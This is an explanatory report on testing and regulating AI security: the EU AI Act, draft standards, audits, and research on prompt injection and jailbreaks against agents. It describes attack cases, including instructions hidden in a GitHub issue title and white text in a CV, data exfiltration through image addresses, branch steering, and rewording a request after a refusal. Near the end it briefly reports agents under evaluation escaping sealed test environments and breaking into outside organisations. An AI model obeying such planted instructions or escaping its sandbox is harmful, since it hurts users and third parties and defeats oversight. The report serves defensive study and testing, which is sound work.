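The argument against checklists is that a system can pass every item and still be compromised, because attackers combine weaknesses that a checklist treats separately. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a blog post on AISVS, gives an example involving Cline, an AI coding tool. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could compromise Cline's releases by opening a GitHub issue with an instruction hidden in its title. The AI model processing the issue would install a malicious package, which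 would then corrupt a build cache and steal the credentials used to publish Cline's extension.

This attack passes through input handling, the agent's permissions, the build system and credential storage, which AISVS divides among several chapters. Each control could meet its requirement and the attack could still work. For example, credentials that rotate every month comply with C9.4.3, but they are still valid when someone steals them.

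The same example also supports using checklists, because an attack with four stages fails if a control blocks any one of them. Beard notes that AISVS includes requirements for isolating tools and for human approval of high-impact actions. Either could have stopped the installation of an unknown package if the developers had applied it to that step. Checking for such controls takes less effort than relying on a red team to discover that they are missing.

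A failed requirement is therefore much more informative than a passed one. If an agency can't show that its assistant's credentials ever change, the retailer has found a weakness without needing an attack to prove it. If the agency passes every Level 2 requirement, the retailer should still ask who tried to break the assistant, how long they spent and whether they considered the delivery note.

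## Laws that leave the test to standards bodies and auditors

OWASP's checklist is voluntary, but from December 2027 companies that sell certain high-risk AI systems in Europe will have to comply with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act leaves the technical detail to standards bodies rather than specifying a test, and for many systems it leaves the checking to the company that made the system.

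*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment. Or its use may appear in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

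The CV screener from NIST's outline is a better example than the parcel assistant, which is probably not high-risk because tracking deliveries isn't on the list. Suppose a software firm sells the screener to employers, and an applicant uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction to rank the CV first. The Act calls the firm the "provider" and the employer the "deployer". Article 15 requires the screener to resist this kind of manipulation but doesn't specify how many hidden instructions may succeed before the screener fails to comply.

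### How a standard earns a presumption of conformity

The firm could try to prove that its safeguards are appropriate, but following a harmonised standard is easier. The European Commission requests a standard, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes it. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

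Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that this presumption shifts the burden of evidence but does not remove the duty to comply. A firm that follows a standard can cite a shared method that the Commission has already accepted, instead of having to justify each part of its own approach.

Each harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity with only part of the Act. The first, EN 18286, concerns quality management systems, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as giving that presumption for Article 17. A provider that follows it gets no presumption on cybersecurity. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, compliance with EN 18286 is mainly evidence about the organisation.

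A standards body can't create the presumption alone, because a harmonised standard needs a specific EU request and a citation in the Official Journal (ETSI, 2025). ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, is a European Standard but doesn't create the presumption under the Act.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft from May 2026, is intended to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves the security of servers and networks to conventional standards, so it doesn't cover an unpatched web server that lets a thief steal the CVs.

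The provider first describes the circumstances in which the system will operate and the assets that need protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and chooses measures against five kinds of attack or weakness: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each, the draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. "Control" here refers only to measures that limit or manage the consequences of an attack.

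The CV screener's provider might prevent data poisoning by restricting who can add training records, and detect it by looking for unusual patterns. It could respond to an attack by withdrawing the affected model, and resolve the problem by retraining on clean data. It could limit the consequences by designing the screener so that a recruiter reviews every rejection.

The applicant's white text is an indirect prompt injection under the draft's definitions because the instruction arrives inside a document. But the clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, while the five main categories take up about eleven pages. The provider of a screener built on a language model may therefore find less guidance on prompt injection, the screener's most obvious weakness, than on data poisoning.

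Unlike ETSI, CEN-CENELEC put the requirements and the testing rules in one draft document. Clause 11 covers when to test, which types of test to use and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. It has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team testing, and for acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal.

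Those criteria are unlikely to include detailed pass marks for each type of system, because the whole testing clause is only about three pages long. A single page contains the heading on acceptance criteria, red-team testing, another kind of test and the start of the next clause.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't set pass marks that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods and evidence, with separate profiles that set the pass marks for each sector.

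They also suggest a way to make tests of unpredictable systems repeatable. A laboratory would check that the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, rather than expect identical outputs. For example, a tester could take 1,000 CVs that the screener rejects, add the hidden instruction to a copy of each and run the copies. If 20 copies reach the shortlist, but five of the unaltered CVs also reach it when rerun, the hidden text probably accounts for only about 15 of the 20. Another laboratory should get similar figures, and a profile for recruitment could set the maximum acceptable number.

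The draft also allows for immature technology by letting a provider use an alternative when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This keeps the standard usable as defences change, but someone has to judge whether the justification is good enough. CEN-CENELEC state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, so a successful attack on the screener wouldn't by itself show that the provider had broken the standard.

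### When the rules and the standard will apply

Requirements for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The EU postponed both dates in July 2026. Legislators explained in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

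CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their members began the formal enquiry on prEN 18282 in May 2026, and the German comment period closed on 15 July, according to DIN (2026). The catalogue entry for the draft gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. The draft carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided to skip the final vote on some delayed AI standards if the enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. For these standards, CEN and CENELEC will leave comments from the enquiry until the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a laboratory that reported an untestable clause in July may still have to work with that clause in the first edition.

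Providers won't get the presumption of conformity from prEN 18282 until it becomes applicable as a harmonised standard, which takes more than publication. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. With the same three-month gap, prEN 18282 would become applicable in April 2027, seven to eight months before the first high-risk requirements apply. A missed deadline or a critical review by the Commission would leave providers with less time.

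The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add a rule for systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. These systems count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they fulfil the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. But one condition is that the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the provider still has to work out what "appropriate" means.

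The amendments also refine a duty that could make testing easier. If the CV screener's provider builds it on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Act gives the provider a stronger basis for requesting the developer's documentation and test findings, which ETSI only recommends sharing. The agreement will determine how much access the provider's testers get.

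### Who assesses a high-risk system

Whether a high-risk system needs an outside assessor depends on why it counts as high-risk. The assessor is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. The table simplifies the rules that Jacobs and colleagues set out, and omits the special arrangements for police, immigration and asylum authorities. It reflects the July 2026 amendments, which moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I.

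| Type of system | Example | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics in Annex III | Face identification | The provider or a notified body if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III | CV screening | The provider |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Certain toys and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |
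| AI in products under Section B of Annex I | Vehicles and machinery | Nobody under the AI Act's own procedures |

The provider of the CV screener assesses its own product with or without a harmonised standard, so no outsider has to try the white-text attack before the screener goes on sale. A better standard would give the provider clearer tests, but the provider would still run them itself.

For biometric systems, harmonised standards can determine who does the assessment. If no harmonised standard covers the relevant requirements, the provider has to use a notified body. Once the standards are available, a provider that fully applies them can choose to do the assessment itself. A vague acceptance criterion would then matter more, because the provider would interpret it and would benefit from a lenient interpretation.

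Jacobs and colleagues doubt that assessment procedures written for physical products always suit AI. Their objection is strongest when applied to how the Act classifies AI in products. The law on medical devices, for example, may require an outside assessment because a device can injure a patient, however easily an attacker could manipulate its software. If a product's own law doesn't require an outside assessment, the AI in it doesn't become high-risk by this route, even if it is vulnerable to attack.

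The researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors and so has an interest in how the system develops. They finished their article before the July amendments, which added an assessment of the provider's quality management system to the procedure for products. The amendments also allow existing notified bodies to assess the AI requirements, so an organisation that has spent decades examining medical devices may have to judge whether a red team tested an AI system thoroughly enough.

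### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many assistants. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers must also ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

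These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. But by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. No harmonised standard therefore sets out the standardised protocols that Article 55 refers to. The Commission instead points providers to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Providers can use the code to show how they comply, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

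Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk, and part of it concerns the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Under the Code, each company sets a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, and it must account for the model's current and expected capabilities. The company then adopts protections to meet the goal. Any alternatives to the measures the Code lists must achieve the same objectives.

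Naming the attacker improves on the word "adequate", because a reader can then ask whether the protections suit that attacker. It also gives a tester the first part of a threat model. But each company still chooses how ambitious to be. One might plan for foreign intelligence services while another decides it doesn't expect them, and both could report that they had met their goals.

The Code deals separately with safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and further training meant to remove them. Evaluators should examine whether a safeguard works as planned, whether someone could get around it and whether it is likely to become less effective. They should also try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could.

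The Code treats 20 working days as a sign that an evaluation team has had enough time for most risks. Many participants in the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied had far less. But time measures effort, and the Code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so each company defines the level of risk it will accept.

Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. They don't need evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. They can also proceed without evaluators if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and find nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but the company decides how much the missing evaluation matters.

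### Security levels defined by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the best-known example of defining security by which attackers a developer can stop. They propose five levels, and a developer reaches a level if its systems can probably stop the corresponding attacker from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
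|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

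These levels are more specific than the Code's Security Goal. Two companies that aim for SL3 have the same attacker in mind, including its rough headcount and budget. RAND also lists protective measures for each level, which gives engineers a starting point.

Later work has concentrated on the highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a group of AI and security specialists, is working out what that level would require of buildings, networks, hardware, supply chains and staff. It aims to have designs ready before companies need them, since a data centre is hard to rebuild after it opens. *AI Security Priorities* proposes elite red teams for testing.

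A developer could test SL3 fairly realistically by hiring ten professionals for several months, which would be expensive but affordable for a large AI company. Nobody can hire the SL5 attacker, a state that may have unpublished ways to break into common software and can tamper with equipment before delivery or threaten an employee's family. A lawful tester can't do most of this, and the people who know what the most capable states can do are rarely free to explain it.

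The results would also be hard to interpret, because "can probably stop" is a claim about probability and a developer might manage only one or two year-long exercises. Even if each attack had a 50% chance of success, two independent attacks would both fail a quarter of the time. The absence of known thefts isn't reassuring either, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace.

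Assessors can check the measures on the list and test parts of the defence. They can give the red team the kind of access a state might gain, such as an administrator's account, and see whether it can copy the weights out before anyone notices. Some limits don't depend much on the attacker's skill. If the weights take up one terabyte and the network allows only one megabit per second to leave the protected servers, copying all of them over that connection would take about 93 days. A tester can measure the limit and check how soon an alarm goes off.

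The test would not cover an employee who walks out with a disk. A developer that passes many such tests has good evidence that particular protections work, but still needs expert judgement to claim SL5 as a whole.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct.

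An annual audit brings in an outside auditor, which the EU doesn't require for the CV screener. A register helps developers find an auditor and gives the public somewhere to complain about a bad one. But being on the register doesn't show that an auditor can attack a language model. An annual audit may also miss several new models and many smaller updates released between audits.

Auditors need criteria for what counts as a pass, which an audit date and a register don't provide. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against established accounting rules and follow separate rules for conducting the audit. AI auditors don't yet have generally accepted rules of either kind for the security of advanced models.

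An auditor could judge a developer against its own published safety policy. This is practical because the policy should describe what the developer does, and it would expose broken promises. But it also rewards developers for promising less. If one developer commits to a month of outside red teaming before every release and another commits only to "regular testing", the second will find it much easier to get a clean report.

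If auditors judge developers directly against a law, every developer faces the same wording, but each auditor has to set the threshold for terms such as "appropriate" and "adequate". Developers would then have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have already criticised the EU for letting private bodies assess providers with whom they have contracts.

An outside standard would make audits easier to compare. Auditors could borrow from NIST's assessment procedures, AISVS and RAND's security levels, but none of these combines a named attacker, a test procedure and a pass mark for a frontier model. Until a standard does, auditors need to report which criteria they used, who chose them, and how much time and access the testers had.

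## What happened when published defences met new attacks

Testers' time and access can affect a security test's result more than the defence does. Since January 2025, several research groups have tried new attacks on AI systems that had resisted known ones. Most of this work concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a database. It concentrates on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. If the agent carries out a planted instruction, the attacker has hijacked it.

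### From 11% to 81% on the same model

In January 2025, NIST's CAISI published an early comparison of old and new attacks in a blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The researchers tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich on which this model was among the best at resisting hijacking.

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each, a user gives the agent an ordinary task. While working on it, the agent reads data in which an attacker has hidden a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

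The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then built new attacks with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, so they couldn't raise the score by tailoring an attack to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A buyer who accepted any rate below 20% would have passed the agent on the first test and failed the same agent on the second.

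The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a retailer's parcel assistant to hijack it.

CAISI looked separately at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The file theft rarely worked but would do far more damage than an unwanted email, so the average is a poor measure of the risk.

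When the researchers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each independent try had a 57% chance of success on every task, the attacker would have succeeded at least once on almost all of them, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

The benchmark itself had faults, and CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs and extending it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a scenario in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill's contents. The agent can't complete the user's task even if it resists the attack, so the scenario makes a good defence look less useful than it is.

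### Twelve defences, retested

CAISI tested a model, but many companies also sell or publish defences that can be added to a model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested 12 of these defences. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. They had tested with fixed lists of attacks or with generic search programs on small budgets. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence, and raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of them.

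Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and others target prompt injection. They work in four ways:

- **Prompting** adds instructions or markers to help the model keep to the user's request. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- **Training** exposes the model to examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign's developers reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the new attacks reached 96%.
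- **Filters** are separate models that look for attacks in what the main model reads or writes.
- **Secret checks** rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions.

For most of the agent tests, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search. One language model proposes an attack, the program runs it against the defended agent, and another model scores the result. The search uses the best attempts to guide the next round and makes at most 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's fixed attack for two of the four models they tested.

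| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
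| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never hijacked GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A vendor who tested with that attack on that model could report a perfect score for a product that did nothing. The search shows that some defences helped GPT-5 Mini, but attackers still won in about half the scenarios or more.

The researchers left out tasks that Protect AI's filter made impossible, so its row isn't exactly comparable with the others. The search can also give quite different results from one run to the next. For both reasons, the 81% on GPT-5 Mini doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.

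PIGuard did best against the search on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. A buyer would not learn of this drop from a certificate that gave only the attack success rate.

Knowledge of how MELON worked also made the attack more successful. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search had a 76% success rate without that knowledge and 95% with the published description and code. A tester who treats the design as secret therefore assumes a weaker attacker, which may be unrealistic for a defence that anyone can read about.

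### People against programs

The same researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search ran only once on each. Individuals did less well than the group. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A buyer who hires one red teamer could get any of these results.

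The competition also exposed a problem with judging a defence by the share of attempts that succeed. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The difference probably arose because different people, with different skills, made different numbers of attempts in the two challenges. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent so much easier to attack.

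Automated scoring can go wrong too. In one experiment, the attacking program learned to repeat a phrase, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't exploited the scoring. Without this check, a laboratory could fail a product whose defences are sound.

The results are strong evidence against the original claims of near-zero attack success, but weaker evidence about everyday risk. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how many resources that would take. They also accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attackers.

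### A competition against 13 models

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a larger competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models from 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Several co-authors work for companies whose models were tested, but participants saw the models only under randomised names.

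The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To win, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in almost every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and then omit it from the summary it gave its user. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model judged the reply.

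Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and broke every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt and include attempts by beginners. The per-scenario rate for Opus 4.5 was 35%, since participants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers did not run out of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similarly worrying results from an earlier competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. On a selected subset, a single query produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the share approached 100% for most models.

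Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports this one-way pattern.

Testing with a fixed list of attacks can therefore miss weaknesses. If the attacks were developed against weak models, a strong model may resist them all and still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it. Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had broken, so a replay can miss even a weakness that the list covers.

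One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who fixes only the scenario where a red team found such an attack will leave the other scenarios vulnerable.

Attackers in the competition could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which made their task easier than in real life. However, they couldn't adapt their attacks over several turns of a conversation, which made it harder. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. In their one direct comparison, on Kimi K2, reasoning improved resistance to attacks.

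### Newer models and stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, the competition's attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether developers had solved prompt injection or whether the attacks were just outdated.

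The attacker consisted of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could see the best attempts so far, and together they could make up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker's goals were harmless. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the user's agent record made-up health measurements. Using harmless goals tests whether the agent keeps to its user's instructions, rather than whether it refuses to do harm.

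The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
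| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, was by far the most resistant, but attacks still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios when the attacker used its full budget. Attacks on the three open-weight models at the bottom of the table, which anyone can download, succeeded almost every time. A retailer that builds its assistant on one of these models would depend heavily on protections outside the model.

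Those protections were off in the main experiment, and the harmless goals may have made the attacks easier, so these percentages don't apply directly to finished products. In a smaller test with the additional defences on, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six, with only 25 queries for each. An existing open-source attack succeeded in two. The attacking model was GLM-5.3, and a stronger one might have done better.

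OpenAI has also automated its red teaming. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that beat the human competitors' results on Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios. According to the paper, this doesn't make the model better than human red teamers in general. The result is still a change from a year earlier, when people beat the best automated search in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. Making adaptive attacks easier to run helps testers, who can repeat them more often, but it also helps criminals.

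Adaptive attacks also work best for jailbreaks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with an automated attacker. Its strongest family of attacks succeeded on 5.0% of the harmful requests against Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Almost all the successful attacks reworded a request after the model refused it, usually only once or twice. These rates don't measure hijacking, but they show that a little adaptation can make a difference.

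### Making attacks expensive, or making them harmless

One reply defenders give to results like these is that a defence can be worth having even if some attackers get through. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that no model is completely immune and says it aims to make attacks harder and more costly.

Nasr and colleagues' data offer some support for this. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. The extra queries might discourage someone who types each attack by hand, but a program can send them easily.

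The other response is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what happens next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a general rule, that once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action.

The simplest of their six designs suits a customer-service chatbot. The model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order, and never receives the result. With this design, a malicious delivery note would never reach the parcel assistant's model, but the assistant also couldn't explain a genuine note or tell a customer why a parcel was late.

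CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), allows more complicated tasks. It separates planning from reading:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text when the program calls for it. This model can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the data from one step to the next.

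The planner finishes the program before anything opens the delivery note, so the note can't add a step such as sending an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone decides which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions.

The property doesn't protect the data that passes through those steps. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent emails the user's schedule to their boss. An attacker who has planted text in the calendar can't make the agent send any other email, but can change the contents of this one.

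The delivery-note attack from OWASP's test could exploit the same gap. If the program tells the second model to read the note and the neighbour's recent orders before writing a reply, instructions in the note could still lead the model to put the order details in an image's address, without adding any action to the plan. The retailer could prevent this by keeping the note apart from the other records or by having its website block images from outside addresses. CaMeL includes rules on where data may go, and a suitable rule could also stop the attack.

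### What the design costs, and how to check it

How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends on how much the agent has to react to what it finds. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a pop-up or a slow page can disrupt a plan. The planner has to foresee these events without seeing the screen, so an average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo's tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, frontier models kept at most 57% of their performance under this design. Some smaller open-source models improved by up to 19%.

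That is a serious drawback for a general office assistant. It would probably be smaller for a parcel assistant, whose tasks are short and predictable, but the retailer would have to measure it.

Foerster and colleagues also got around the protection with an attack they call branch steering. An attacker puts something misleading on the screen, such as an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent follows a branch already in its plan. The researchers had left out CaMeL's data rules because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to control. They tried to defend against branch steering by comparing several sources of information about the screen, but such checks are only probabilistic, and the researchers designed attacks against them too.

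Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or similar designs, explaining that their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios because the agent's plan didn't depend on the attacker's text. They also warn that these designs suit a limited range of tasks. A fair test would need scenarios where the agent must read something before deciding what to do next. The case for CaMeL therefore rests mainly on reasoning about its structure, which is good evidence that it stops attackers from adding actions but much weaker evidence that it stops them from altering data.

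An assessor can check that structure without guessing how many attacks are enough. For the parcel assistant, the assessor could trace every input to the planning model and confirm that none comes from a delivery note. The assessor could then plant a note, compare the log of actions with the plan, and fail the assistant if it took any unplanned action.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents are allowed to do, similarly reports tests of the system's fixed boundaries separately from how well the model completes its tasks. It also acknowledges that an injected instruction could still cause a harmful action that the rules permit. For example, if the retailer lets its assistant redirect parcels, even perfectly enforced permissions won't stop the assistant from redirecting one to a thief.

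### How long a pass lasts

Three laboratories could test Gemini 4 Argon on the same scenarios and accurately report that attackers hijacked it in 0%, 13% or 34% of them, depending only on which model did the attacking and how many attempts it made. If a certificate leaves out those two facts, a buyer can't know from it which attackers the product resisted.

A pass can also become outdated without any change to the product. Meta SecAlign's 2% was a fair result for the attacks its developers used, but it stopped being a good guide once someone ran adaptive attacks. OWASP's draft robustness chapter requires adaptive attacks only at Level 3.

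But a dated pass is still useful for comparing products. With a limit of 150 attempts, the same attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios against Argon and 97% against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break in both the live competition and the replays. If a product fails against old, published attacks, no further research is needed to confirm that it has a problem.

The success rates don't predict how many customers will suffer an attack, because that number also depends on how many criminals try and what they can reach. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They add that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside messages a day.

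If a system passes a test because of its design, the result should remain valid longer, because even a stronger attacking model can't add a step to a plan it can't influence. The result remains valid only until somebody changes the design, perhaps by letting the planner read delivery notes to give better answers.

Developers and researchers have started to continuously test defences that depend on the model's behaviour. Google describes a programme for its Workspace products that combines human red teaming with a growing catalogue of new attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their results every quarter. A small retailer can't run such a programme, but it can ask its supplier which model carried out the attacks in the last test and repeat the test when a much stronger model comes out, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

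## Responsibility for harm done during a security test

A security test can harm uninvolved people. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of several outside organisations after reaching the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. The agents were acting as attackers because their developers wanted to know how much damage the models could do if misused.

Up to three parties share responsibility for a security test. The developer makes the model, the tester designs the exercise, and the host runs the environment the model works in. One company can have all three roles.

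### Anthropic's tests with an outside partner

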